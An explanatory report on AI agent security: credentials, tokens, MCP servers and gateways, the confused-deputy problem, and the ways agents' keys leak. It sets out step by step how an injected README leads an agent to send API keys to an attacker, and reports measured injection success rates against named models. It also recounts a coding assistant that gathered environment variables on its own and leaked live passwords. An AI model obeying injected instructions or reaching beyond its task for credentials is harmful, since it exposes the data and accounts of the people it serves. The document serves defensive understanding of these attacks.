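# AI agent permissions, credentials and tool access as security weaknesses, and the middleware that pools API keys

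## What does an AI agent need in order to act, and on whose authority does it act?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model produces only text, so the software needs tools, which are functions it can run to do things like read a mailbox, query a database or change a file. Most useful tools need a credential, which is a password, key or token that another service accepts as proof of who is calling. An agent therefore holds access much as an employee or an older kind of program does, and anyone who can mislead the agent or copy its credentials gains some of that access. Many organisations also send their agents' traffic through middleware, software that sits between an agent and the services it calls. This middleware often holds the credentials of many agents.

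In a post on agent identity, NIST, the US standards institute, says many of these difficulties "have plagued identity management systems for decades". But agents differ from traditional software in their workflow, according to Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. Developers write most of a traditional program's workflow in advance, whereas an agent works out its workflow during the task from whatever its input contains, and some of that input comes from strangers.

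A software company might use an AI support agent that reads what arrives in the mailbox where customers write for help. The agent can look up customer records in a database, read the company's private code to see whether a complaint matches a known fault, and read the public issue reports that anyone on the internet can file about the product. It can reply by sending mail from the support address or by posting a public comment on an issue.

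### The agent loop

Suppose a customer writes that the program crashes whenever she exports a report, and an AI model investigates. The model can request an action, but other software has to carry it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a developer guide to the company's Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The software returns the result to the model, which can then request another action.

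1. The agent's software sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, its purpose and the arguments it takes.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names one tool and fills in its arguments: look up the customer with this email address. Nothing has yet happened in the database.
3. The software reads the call, connects to the database with the password it holds, and runs the query.
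4. The software sends the model a new request, which contains the conversation so far and the customer's record.
5. The model returns another tool call, perhaps a search of the code for the export function, or a final answer. The loop ends when the model stops requesting tools.

OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for the company's models, and its sample tools include account lookups and refunds, which are similar to a support agent's daily work. In a common variation, the model provider runs step 3 on its own servers for a few tools, such as web search, and the customer's software receives only the result.

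The credential enters at step 3 and belongs to the software. The model receives a tool's description and the result of running it, so it can direct the use of a credential that never appears in its text. Step 3 is also the last point at which the company can refuse the request. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends treating the model as an untrusted generator of code, whose output the software must validate before running it. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the software already knows. For example, if the software has the order number, the refund tool should not take one as an argument. OpenAI gives this advice to reduce the model's work, but following it also prevents text in the conversation from changing which order the company refunds.

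Step 4 carries the opposite risk. Kim and colleagues divide tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something outside the agent. The support agent has both, and whatever a retrieval tool returns is part of the model's input when the model chooses the next execution tool.

### Credentials and permissions

A tool call must pass two checks before it takes effect. Authentication establishes who is calling. The mail service, for example, receives the agent's token and recognises the support account. Authorisation determines what that caller may do, so the service then checks whether the account may send mail as well as read it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, warn against confusing authorisation with the tool list, which shows only what an agent is able to call. They also treat each boundary separately, so permission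 to read a document need not include permission to send it anywhere. The support agent may read a customer's record to answer that customer, but that permission does not cover mailing the record to somebody else, even though the agent has a mail tool and the mail service would accept the message.

An API key is a credential, usually long-lived, that lets a program use a service and often determines which account pays. In a sample request from Anthropic, the key is in a header, a labelled line before the body of the request.

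*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. OAuth is the widely used standard that lets an account owner give a program access without handing over the password. The owner approves, an authorisation server issues a token, and the program presents that token to the service. The support agent's mailbox token is a bearer token. Such tokens can be short-lived. The sample in Jones and Hardt expires after 3,600 seconds and comes with a second token for obtaining a replacement. Most API keys and plain passwords are also bearer credentials, but without the expiry.

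A scope is the list of actions that a credential permits. The support agent's repository token, for example, might let the agent read code, read issues and write comments, but not change code. Jones and Hardt set no common vocabulary for scopes, and each authorisation server defines its own. A company can therefore limit an agent's access only as precisely as the service's scopes allow.

An account that belongs to software is a non-human identity. The support agent might have its own account on the code-hosting service, just as a nightly backup program might. A person can supplement a password with a fingerprint or face scan, but *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent has no biometrics, which leaves it dependent on the secrets its software can present.

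Delegation gives an agent authority to act for a person or another agent while both remain identifiable. Suppose an engineer asks the support agent to reply to an issue. With delegation, the log shows that the agent wrote the comment at the engineer's request. If the agent borrows the engineer's login, the log shows only the engineer. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which models these relations formally, rules out the borrowed login and requires every action to be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it has inherited at that moment. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In the version the IETF (2026) posted in March, the user or system delegates authority to the agent and stays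 visible in both the access decision and the audit trail. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft.

The support agent's authority comes from the company, which opened the accounts and set the scopes. A customer who writes in provides a request and some facts but has no authority over what the agent may open. More generally, Zhou and Zhang argue that information can influence an agent's decision without giving the agent any authority. This distinction is hard to maintain inside the model because everything arrives as text. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a proposal based on the view that this is the deeper problem, because transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, process tool definitions and user instructions as the same kind of token.

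Least privilege is the rule that a program should hold only the access its task needs. A program that only reads customer records, for example, should have a database password that cannot delete them, not an administrator's password. The rule is hard to apply to agents because their tasks can be difficult to predict. The software company doesn't know which file its support agent must read until a complaint comes in. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put this problem to industry as an open question, asking how an organisation can establish least privilege when it cannot fully predict, at deployment, what an agent will need to do.

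### MCP and gateways

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, so developers don't have to write separate code to connect to each service. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how a company exposes its data through an MCP server and an AI application connects to that server as an MCP client. By July 2026 developers were downloading the protocol's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

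MCP standardises the connection but leaves much of the access control to whoever runs it. The specification's *Authorization* section (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes authorisation optional. Where a web-based server uses it, the client must attach a bearer token to every request. If the token's scope is `files:read` and the agent tries to write a file, the server should refuse and name the missing scope, `files:write`. The client can then ask for a token with wider scope. Servers must reject tokens meant for any other service. An MCP server that runs on the agent's own machine and exchanges messages with it directly takes its credentials from the environment instead, which is the group of settings a program receives when it starts.

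A gateway is middleware that an organisation runs between its own applications and the model providers or tools they use. It stores the provider key, which is the API key for the model company's service, and gives each internal user or agent a separate virtual key. When the support agent sends a request, the gateway checks the agent's virtual key, replaces it with the provider key and forwards the request. Because each agent has its own virtual key, the company can cut off one without disturbing the rest. Some gateways spread requests over a shared set of provider keys, which is called key pooling.

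Gateways can also stand in front of tools. Since the July 2026 release, Model Context Protocol (2026) has required web requests to carry the tool's name in a header, which lets a gateway allow or block a call without opening the message. A gateway that checks only that header can stop the agent from sending mail, but it can't distinguish mail to a customer from mail to a stranger, because the recipient's address is among the arguments.

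The support agent holds four credentials.

| Credential | Accepted by | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual key | The company's gateway | Model calls at the company's expense, within the gateway's limits |
| Mailbox token | The mail service | All mail in the support mailbox; sending from the support address |
| Database password | The customer database | Customer records |
| Repository token | The code-hosting service | Private code and public issue reports; public comments on issues |

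Strangers can put text in front of the agent through the mailbox and the issue tracker, and the agent can send text out to the public through both. The company would least like the customer records and the private code to get out this way.

### What a bearer token proves

When the mail service receives a request with the mailbox token, it can check that the token is genuine, has not expired and has a scope that covers the action. A stolen copy passes the same checks as the support agent's token, because it is the same string of characters and nothing in it ties it to the program that first received it. The service might notice an unfamiliar network address or an odd hour, but an attacker working from the agent's own machine can avoid both.

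The log is little help afterwards, since it attributes the thief's actions to the agent's account. Scope and expiry limit the damage. A thief who steals a one-hour token has access for at most an hour, unless they also stole the token used to replace it, while an API key without an expiry date works until somebody notices and revokes it. The first version of the draft by Kasselman and colleagues called such keys "an antipattern for agent identity", meaning a common practice to avoid, as quoted in *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, a commentary by the security vendor SecureW2. The stated reasons are that static keys convey no identity, tend to last a long time and are hard to replace.

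A valid token also doesn't show that the call was made for a good reason. If a stranger's email gets the support agent to forward a customer's record, the request still comes from the right program and machine, with the right token.

### Three routes to harm

An attacker who wants what the support agent can reach may deceive the agent, steal one of its credentials, or take over the middleware.

An attacker can deceive an agent without breaking into any system. He files a public issue that contains instructions, the agent reads it while working, and the model follows the text as though the company had written it. This is prompt injection, and it makes the agent a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate access for him. The recent incidents that Kim and colleagues list include prompt injections that reached private repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting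 service. Dehghantanha advises operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Someone who steals an agent's credentials can bypass both the model and the limits of its tool list. For example, they might find the database password in a log file and try it from elsewhere. If it works, they can reach every record that the account can read, even if the agent's lookup tool fetches only one customer at a time.

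An intruder who controls the gateway gets the provider key and the prompts and replies of every agent that uses the gateway. The intruder can also alter replies on their way back to an agent. Because the agent's software acts on the tool calls in those replies, this comes close to choosing the agent's actions. Dehghantanha places the components that store secrets and issue credentials in the trusted computing base, the set of components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system.

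The repair depends on what went wrong. Revoking the mailbox token stops a thief from using it, but it doesn't stop anyone from deceiving the agent, because the replacement token goes to the same agent reading the same mail. After a break-in at the gateway, the company has to replace every credential stored there, of which the support agent's virtual key is the least important.

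## Why does an agent's access reach further than its task?

The support agent might need one database lookup, one code search and one email to handle a complaint about a failed export. But its credentials are the same for every task, so it can also read every other customer's record, the rest of the company's private code and all the mail in the support mailbox. Computer scientists call this ambient authority, meaning access that is available to every action a program takes, whether or not the task needs it.

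*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) distinguishes over-powerful tools from ambient authority. A command line, for example, is an over-powerful tool for an agent that only needs to read a few files. Ambient authority is access that a tool gets from the environment in which it runs. If the agent's machine holds a cloud password, every command that runs there can use it, including commands that have nothing to do with the cloud.

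Agents sometimes use more powerful tools than a task needs. Goel gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five tools, including file tools and a command line, and a task that it could do with the file tools alone. The agent still used the command line in 4 of 10 runs.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than AI agents. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. Tymshare let it save them by giving it permission to write to any file in the compiler's directory, which also contained the billing records.

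A customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that file, and let the compiler overwrite the bills. The request would have failed if the system had checked the customer's permissions instead.

Hardy couldn't find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote to a file of the customer's choice was correct when written, and became dangerous only when Tymshare gave the compiler an extra permission for an unrelated purpose. The compiler then had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and "no way to keep them apart", so Hardy called it a confused deputy. *Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Texas, attributes the failure to "too much ambient authority".

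Tymshare first tried to fix the problem by adding a command that let the compiler state whose authority it was using. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and some permissions had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of typing its name. A customer who has no right to the billing file has no capability for it to give.

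A stranger who writes to the support agent is in much the same position as Tymshare's customer. He can name another customer's record, though he has no right to open it. If the agent looks up whatever record a message mentions, the database checks the agent's password and returns the record. The stranger can also suggest which steps the agent should take, whereas Tymshare's customer could only supply a file name to a program whose author had already written the steps.

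### How text becomes an authorised action

A stranger can suggest actions to an agent through prompt injection, which NIST also calls agent hijacking. Goel gives the example of a coding agent that searches repositories, runs tests and writes documentation. The agent needs a command line for this work. It runs in a container, an isolated environment for a program, where settings called environment variables hold API keys. From there it can also reach the company's internal services.

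1. An attacker adds instructions to the repository's README, the file that introduces a project to its readers. The instructions present certain commands as a normal part of analysing the code.
2. The agent opens the README, since reading documentation is part of its job. The attacker's text is now in the model's input along with the user's request.
3. The model treats the commands as part of the task and returns a tool call that requests them.
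4. The agent's software runs the commands. Like any other program in the container, they can read the API keys.
5. The commands send the keys to a machine that the attacker controls.

The attacker exploits no software flaw at any stage. The text becomes an authorised action at stage 4, where the operating system checks which account is running the command, not who originated it. Dehghantanha classes this as privilege escalation, in which an attacker uses the agent's access to do something he couldn't do directly. Attackers usually do this to achieve something else, such as stealing data or money.

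When Goel tested a version of this attack, the agent leaked secrets in 9 of 10 runs, and in 5 of 10 after he added a filter for suspicious content. In another test, the agent exposed secrets from its environment variables in all 10 runs. Removing the secrets from the environment ended the leaks, and the agent still completed its task every time. The tests had few runs and used GPT-5.1, which is now an old model, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. Removing the secrets should still work with newer models, because an agent can't leak a key it can't access.

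An agent in an isolated container can sometimes reach systems outside it. In another of Goel's examples, an agent can start a company's deployment pipeline, the automated system that tests new code and puts it into service. The agent doesn't have the pipeline's passwords for the company's live systems, but it can write a script and have the pipeline run it.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

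The best current models ignore most injected instructions, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this at Google DeepMind with 100 simulated tasks in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each task, an agent uses several tools for a user, and the attacker can add text to the last tool's result. In one, the user is booking a tutoring session, and the attacker wants the agent to enter blood pressure and heart rate readings in a health tracker.

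An attack counted as successful only if the model's next step was to call the attacker's chosen tool with almost exactly the chosen arguments. The researchers picked actions that were harmless but unrelated to the user's request, so recognising dangerous requests would not help a model resist the attack; it had to ignore instructions from the wrong source.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents, which shared notes and saw how the target responded to each attempt. Together they had up to 320 tries at each task. With Google's Gemini 4 Argon running the attack, these were the results:

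| Target model | Tasks in which it resisted 150 tries | Tasks in which it resisted all 320 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

The last three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They look far safer in a test where the attacker can't adapt. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 11 open-weight models against a single fixed message that pretends to come from the user. The message succeeded in at most 0.2% of attempts on Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but 45.4% on the weakest model. The two tests use different tasks, but that can hardly explain a difference this large, so an attacker who can keep revising a message is much more dangerous than one who sends a fixed message.

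The attacker's skill matters too. When three weaker Gemini models ran the DeepMind attack, none of them broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 tries. Attacks written by people are also becoming less effective. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the same competition series now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

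DeepMind's conditions favoured the attacker in some respects. The researchers switched off the defences that Google runs outside its Gemini models, and they let the attacker see how the model responded to each attempt, which a stranger emailing a support address can't do. Hundreds of odd emails might also attract attention. But the stranger could test attacks on his own copy of an open-weight model and send only the one that worked. In a smaller test with Google's outside defences on, a weaker attacker still broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 tasks within 25 tries.

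*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which DeepMind did not cover, on long business tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. Injected attacks succeeded in 7.6% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. A company that runs its support agent on any of these models can expect some injected instructions to work, and the damage will depend on what the agent can reach.

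### Tools behind one MCP server

The software company might put the support agent's mail, database and repository tools behind a single MCP server. *AI Identity* lists six weaknesses in how agents get access to tools through such servers.

| Weakness | Effect on the support agent |
|---|---|
| No separate check for each tool | Once it has connected to search code, the agent can also send mail |
| Tools share the server's access | A harmless-looking request can lead one tool to use access meant for another |
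| One server holds every tool's privileges | An intruder on the server can reach mail, records and code together |
| Over-broad discovery | The model sees tools that the task doesn't need, and injected text can direct it to them |
| Scattered logs | An investigator has to piece together one request from several separate logs |
| No link between a call and the consent behind it | The server can't tell whether a customer's question or a stranger's instruction led to a lookup |

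Companies can fix some of these weaknesses with the scope and header checks that MCP already supports, but only where someone has set up the checks.

The missing link between a call and a person's consent is harder to fix, because a valid token doesn't show why the agent made the call. To stop the agent from mailing a customer's record to an attacker, the server would need information showing that the recipient isn't the customer in the record, or that nobody with authority asked for the message. An ordinary tool call doesn't include either piece of information. Tymshare's compiler had the same problem because it had no way to indicate to the operating system on whose behalf it was opening a file.

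### Borrowed rights, old rights and sub-agents

Many agents have no account of their own. *AI Identity* cites a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while the rest run them on shared API keys or employees' credentials. An agent that uses an engineer's login has all of her permissions, so it may be able to delete a repository even if its only job is to comment on issues.

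An agent can also give its users access they don't have themselves. Goel describes an agent that helps developers across a large organisation and uses one powerful set of credentials for all of them. An employee who can't open a repository can ask the agent what is in it, and so can a thief who has broken into that employee's account. To prevent this, the agent would have to act with the rights of the user it was serving, which is one aim of the delegation standards now in development.

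An agent's permissions often outlast the task they were granted for. An agent may work for a few minutes using a token that lasts as long as the original grant, or an API key with no expiry date. Suppose an engineer lets the support agent read a sensitive repository to investigate one complaint. If nobody withdraws the permission, the agent still has it next month, when a stranger's email arrives. An agent's changes can also remain after it stops. Goel's examples include a new account that an attacker could use later and an altered configuration file that affects live systems.

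Sub-agents, which an agent starts to handle part of its work, add to the problem. The support agent might start one to summarise public issue reports, which requires only permission to read issues. If the support agent passes on all four of its credentials, the sub-agent can also read customer records and send mail. This extra access is risky because the sub-agent spends all its time reading text from strangers.

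*AI Identity* sets out a rule called scope attenuation, under which each handover may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. Services can't easily enforce this rule because no widely used token format shows the whole chain of handovers in a form they can verify. Services also lack a shared vocabulary for scopes, so software can't reliably tell whether one service's list of permissions is narrower than another's.

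### Counting the leak paths

For an injected instruction to leak data, an agent must read untrusted text, have access to something private and be able to send information out. Goel cites the programmer Simon Willison, who named this combination the "lethal trifecta". The support agent has several of each:

| Untrusted inputs | Private sources | Outward channels |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Support mailbox | Outgoing email |
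| Public issue reports | Customer database | Public comments |
| | Private code | |

Any combination of one item from each column is a possible leak path. For example, one path starts with an instruction in a public issue, goes through the customer database and ends in an email to the attacker. There are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 paths. If the company stops the agent from posting public comments, 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 remain.

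One new tool can add many paths because the numbers multiply. A web browser would give the agent another untrusted input, since anyone can publish a page, and another outward channel, since a request for a page can carry data to whoever runs the site. The number of paths would rise from 12 to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

This counts possible paths without weighting them by likelihood. Removing public comments halves the count but might reduce the risk by much less, because an attacker would probably prefer a private email to a comment that the company's staff could see. The count also treats a leak of one record the same as a leak of the whole database, and it leaves out other harms, such as deleted files. It is most useful for deciding whether a tool is worth adding.

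### The case for broad access

An agent with too little access can't do its job, and it's hard to predict what access it will need. Goel's coding agent can't run tests without a command line. A company could limit the support agent to records that match the sender's address, but then the agent couldn't help a customer who wrote from a new address.

Hardy ran into the same difficulty at Tymshare. Whenever the company restricted the kinds of file that programs could open, it broke legitimate programs, and whenever it added a permission, it created holes in programs that had been secure. When he last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Somebody has to write and maintain rules like these, and a mistake in them can stop useful work.

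In Goel's experiment, a shorter list of tools stopped the agent from using the command line unnecessarily, but its success rate at the task fell from 70% to 60%. With ten runs in each condition, that is a difference of one run, which could easily be chance. Removing secrets from the environment did not reduce the number of completed tasks. An agent may well need a powerful tool without needing every credential in its environment. For example, a coding agent can run most tests without the passwords to the company's live systems.

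The incentives still favour broad access. When an agent has too few permissions, a task fails and somebody complains the same day, while excess permissions cause no visible trouble until an attacker uses them. A company can also keep access broad and have software or a person check risky calls before they run, but those checks take time and can fail.

Some of an agent's access can be removed with little inconvenience. If the support agent only drafts its public comments and an engineer posts them, the company loses a few minutes a day and removes half of the leak paths. It can't remove the agent's access to incoming email, because reading that email is the agent's job.

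## How do agents' credentials leak?

A credential can leak from any place that holds a copy, and agents create a lot of copies. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace what happens when a user pastes an API key into a conversation with an agent. The key enters the model's context, which is all the text the model receives with a request. The agent's software may then copy the key into the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, error messages and any code the agent writes. Most of these places are designed to keep text and make it easy to find.

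### Configuration files and environment variables

The support agent's database password probably starts in a configuration file or an environment variable, as most programs' credentials do. In *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* (2025), Winterford, Vakil and colleagues at Okta, which sells identity software, examined how Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code handle credentials for MCP servers on the user's computer. Each application reads the credentials from a configuration file and passes them to the server when the server starts. A server that connects to GitHub, for example, stops with an error if the file contains no GitHub token.

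The default settings let every user account on the computer read these files. Malware can read them too, and backup software may copy them elsewhere. Running the server in a container still exposes the token to anyone who can inspect the container's settings.

Programs have kept passwords in files like these for decades. Agents increase the risk because each new tool tends to need another credential, so one file can end up holding credentials for many services. The agent can often read the file too.

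### The model's context

A coding agent reads the files in a project, often including `.env`, a file of environment variables that commonly contains passwords. Sonar's *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents* explains that these values become part of the prompt, which the model provider and any gateway in between may log. The developer's company can replace a leaked password, but it can't search or delete somebody else's logs. Sonar, which sells software that blocks such leaks, cites a researcher who put a fake API key and database password in a `.env` file and captured the traffic from xAI's coding agent, Grok Build. Both appeared in full because the agent was uploading the developer's entire repository.

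An agent can also look for credentials without an attacker prompting it. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it collected the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. By its own account, the assistant leaked production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files in ten sessions. TechRadar tagged the story with a product from the security vendor NordLayer, so the account may have a commercial source. One case can't show how often this happens, but the behaviour is easy to understand. A programmer who couldn't find a setting might also list every variable, but the agent's list goes to the model instead of staying on the programmer's screen.

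Debugging output causes the same problem on a larger scale. Programmers often print tokens and other values while testing a program, and sometimes forget to remove the print statements. Whatever a tool prints goes back to the model, so an injected instruction, or even a user's question, can make the model reveal the token.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured credential leaks in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that extend an agent. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace and ran the suspicious ones in isolation with fake credentials. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. Developers had built 83 of these to do harm and had made mistakes in the other 437. Of the 1,371 accidental flaws, 1,007 exposed credentials through printed output. One skill for Google Workspace printed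 both its access token and the token for renewing it.

Users also hand over keys themselves. *WildCode Revisited* (2025), a study of code written by chatbots, found real secrets in users' messages in 111 conversations, and some of the keys still worked. Agents can also spread credentials by posting in public. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) counted 572 strings that looked like API keys from 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Those were pattern matches, so some may have been examples or fakes.

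### Commands and saved approvals

Some credentials leak through a tool call's arguments. In 77 of the skills that Chen and colleagues studied, the code put a credential on the command line or in a similar place, where other programs on the machine can read it and the agent's software may log it.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, gave such credentials a route to the public internet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben*, describes how it works:

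1. A developer asks Claude Code to look something up in a database. The agent proposes a command that contains the password.
2. The developer approves the command and chooses "don't ask again".
3. Claude Code saves the whole command, with the password, as an approval rule in a settings file in the project folder.
4. The developer publishes the project, and the settings file goes with it.

The security company Apiiro searched GitHub for these files and published its results on 5 November 2026. According to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), Apiiro examined 104,185 public copies and found 1,379 secrets in 1,122 of them, about 1%. Older versions of files, shared settings and saved conversations with the agent brought the total to 2,539 secrets. Apiiro didn't try to use the credentials, so it doesn't know how many still worked. The head of Claude Code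 later said that Anthropic was considering a way to remove secrets from the saved commands.

The secrets build up as developers approve more commands. Cornelißen reports that one in ten settings files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Apiiro also reproduced the leak with newer Claude models, as expected, since the software saves the command whichever model wrote it. Of the 16 coding agents that Apiiro compared, only Claude Code stored the full command by default.

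The same file had already turned up in published software packages. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes a scan of about 46,500 packages. The settings file was in 428 of them, and 33 of those files contained working credentials.

### How many AI keys are in public code?

The largest recent count comes from GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). The company, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, detected 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code added to public GitHub repositories in 2025, 81% more than in 2024. Secrets of every kind rose by 34%, to 28.65 million, while code submissions rose by 43%. Relative to the number of submissions, leaks therefore became slightly rarer overall, but leaks of AI credentials became more common.

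Kenney and colleagues warn that these detections don't show that the credentials worked or that anyone misused them. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files but could confirm only 2,117 as valid. The count of AI secrets also includes keys for search, storage and other supporting services, which can't run a model.

It is less clear whether AI agents or people cause these leaks. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of submissions that developers made with Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all submissions. But people who use coding agents may also build more software that needs keys. For *The New .env*, Radware, another security vendor, scanned about 100,000 instruction files that developers write for their coding agents. It confirmed about 100 valuable secrets, plus 300 lesser ones such as test passwords. Only 10% to 16% of the changes that added these secrets carried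 any sign of an AI author.

Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the project's history in 72% of the skills' hardcoded-credential cases, a very different figure from Radware's. Radware's method gives better evidence of who leaked a particular key because it examines the exact change that introduced the key, though it would miss a developer who used AI without leaving a trace. The two also studied different material. Chen and colleagues looked at skills, which developers often have AI write, while Radware looked at instruction files, which developers tend to write by hand. In many of Radware's cases, a developer had pasted in a working key to get the agent running and forgotten to take it out.

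### Stolen browser sessions

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to log in again. A thief who loads a copy of the token into another browser is logged in as the user, without the password or a second factor such as a code from a phone. Infostealers, malware that copies saved credentials from infected computers, collect these tokens in bulk for sale.

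On 2 August 2026, criminals released data from 5,871 infected computers for free on the messaging service Telegram. Okta analysed the data and found 561 session tokens for Anthropic accounts, of which 164 had not expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly for OpenAI, and 555 other tokens that probably belonged to AI services. Across these two groups, 1,843 tokens had not expired. The data also included 24 API keys that still worked.

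Okta concludes that most of the infected computers held session tokens for AI services. That conclusion depends on counting Google logins, which were on 4,144 of the computers but also open Gmail and everything else in a Google account. Anthropic tokens were on 404 of the computers, about 7%. Some of the unexpired tokens may no longer have worked, because a service can cancel a session before its expiry date. The batch shows that thieves already have many AI logins, but it can't establish how common such thefts are because it is a single free release.

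Agents make an infected computer more valuable to an attacker. Okta reports that newer infostealers search for Anthropic and OpenAI keys and for the places where AI tools keep their settings. A stolen session may also reveal old conversations, including any passwords the user pasted into them, and on some accounts it may let the thief use agents that can act in the user's email or files. Browsers can now tie a session token to one device, which makes a copy useless elsewhere, but only on websites that support the feature.

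### The theft of METR's key

In March 2026 someone stole an API key from METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of model credits. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that a researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud computer that held a key for METR's general account. The computer's control panel was on the public internet behind a Google login. AI had written much of the software, and a flaw in it silently turned the login off, leaving the panel open to anyone for several days.

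METR suspects that the attacker looked through lists of newly registered websites for AI projects that might have keys. After finding the panel, the attacker asked an agent for its API key. The attacker also added their own login key so they could return to the machine, and ran models on METR's account for three weeks.

The thief's usage didn't stand out because METR often runs very large tests, which produce many strange errors. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users the requests the provider had rejected for exceeding limits. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to question, and METR had no way to set a spending limit on that key. METR has since added spending alerts where possible and now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public.

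The attacker might have got the API key even if the agent had refused to reveal it. If the attacker used the agent to add the login key, the agent could run commands on the machine, and one of those commands could have read the API key. A working login or a spending limit would have been a better defence than a model less likely to reveal keys.

METR and an outside security firm found no sign that the attacker took anything except the key. In May, attackers probed METR's public systems, possibly looking for access to advanced models. As far as METR can tell, they did not reach private data either.

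### What a thief can do with a model key or a tool token

A stolen model key mainly lets the thief use AI models at the victim's expense, a crime known as LLMjacking. The victim may also run out of quota or have to explain what the thief asked the model to do. A spending limit caps the financial loss. But some model keys are more sensitive. METR puts keys for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, in a higher security category than the key it lost.

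A stolen tool token gives access to data and actions, which a spending limit doesn't protect. Of the 1,379 secrets that Apiiro found in current settings files, 501 could open a database with no further steps, according to *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026). If the support agent's database password leaked, the company could change it within minutes, but the thief might already have copied the customer records.

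A leaked key to an integration platform can be even worse, because these platforms store tokens for many business services so that agents can use them all through one connection. Morag (2026) reports in *The Hidden Attack Surface of Agentic AI* that researchers at the security vendor Cyera found hundreds of public files containing credentials for AI infrastructure, including dozens of keys for integration platforms and search tools.

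To test what someone could do with a leaked key, the researchers set up their own account on a platform called Composio and connected it to Gmail, GitHub and CircleCI (a service that tests and deploys code). Using only the account's Composio key, they retrieved the credentials for all three services in a single request. They could also use the key to read the account's last ten emails. Replacing the key would not shut out a thief who had already taken the credentials, because the Gmail and GitHub tokens work without it. The owner would have to revoke access at each service separately.

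The researchers had given their key full access, but Composio grants none by default. The test therefore shows what a full-access key can do, not how many of the leaked keys have full access.

### Secret scanning

Secret scanners search text for strings that look like credentials, and some then check with the service whether those credentials work. GitHub scans the code it hosts, and some cloud providers automatically disable a leaked key or warn its owner. Many leaked credentials still get past these checks. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), an academic study of 10 million popular websites, found 1,748 valid keys to 14 services in material that the sites sent to visitors' browsers.

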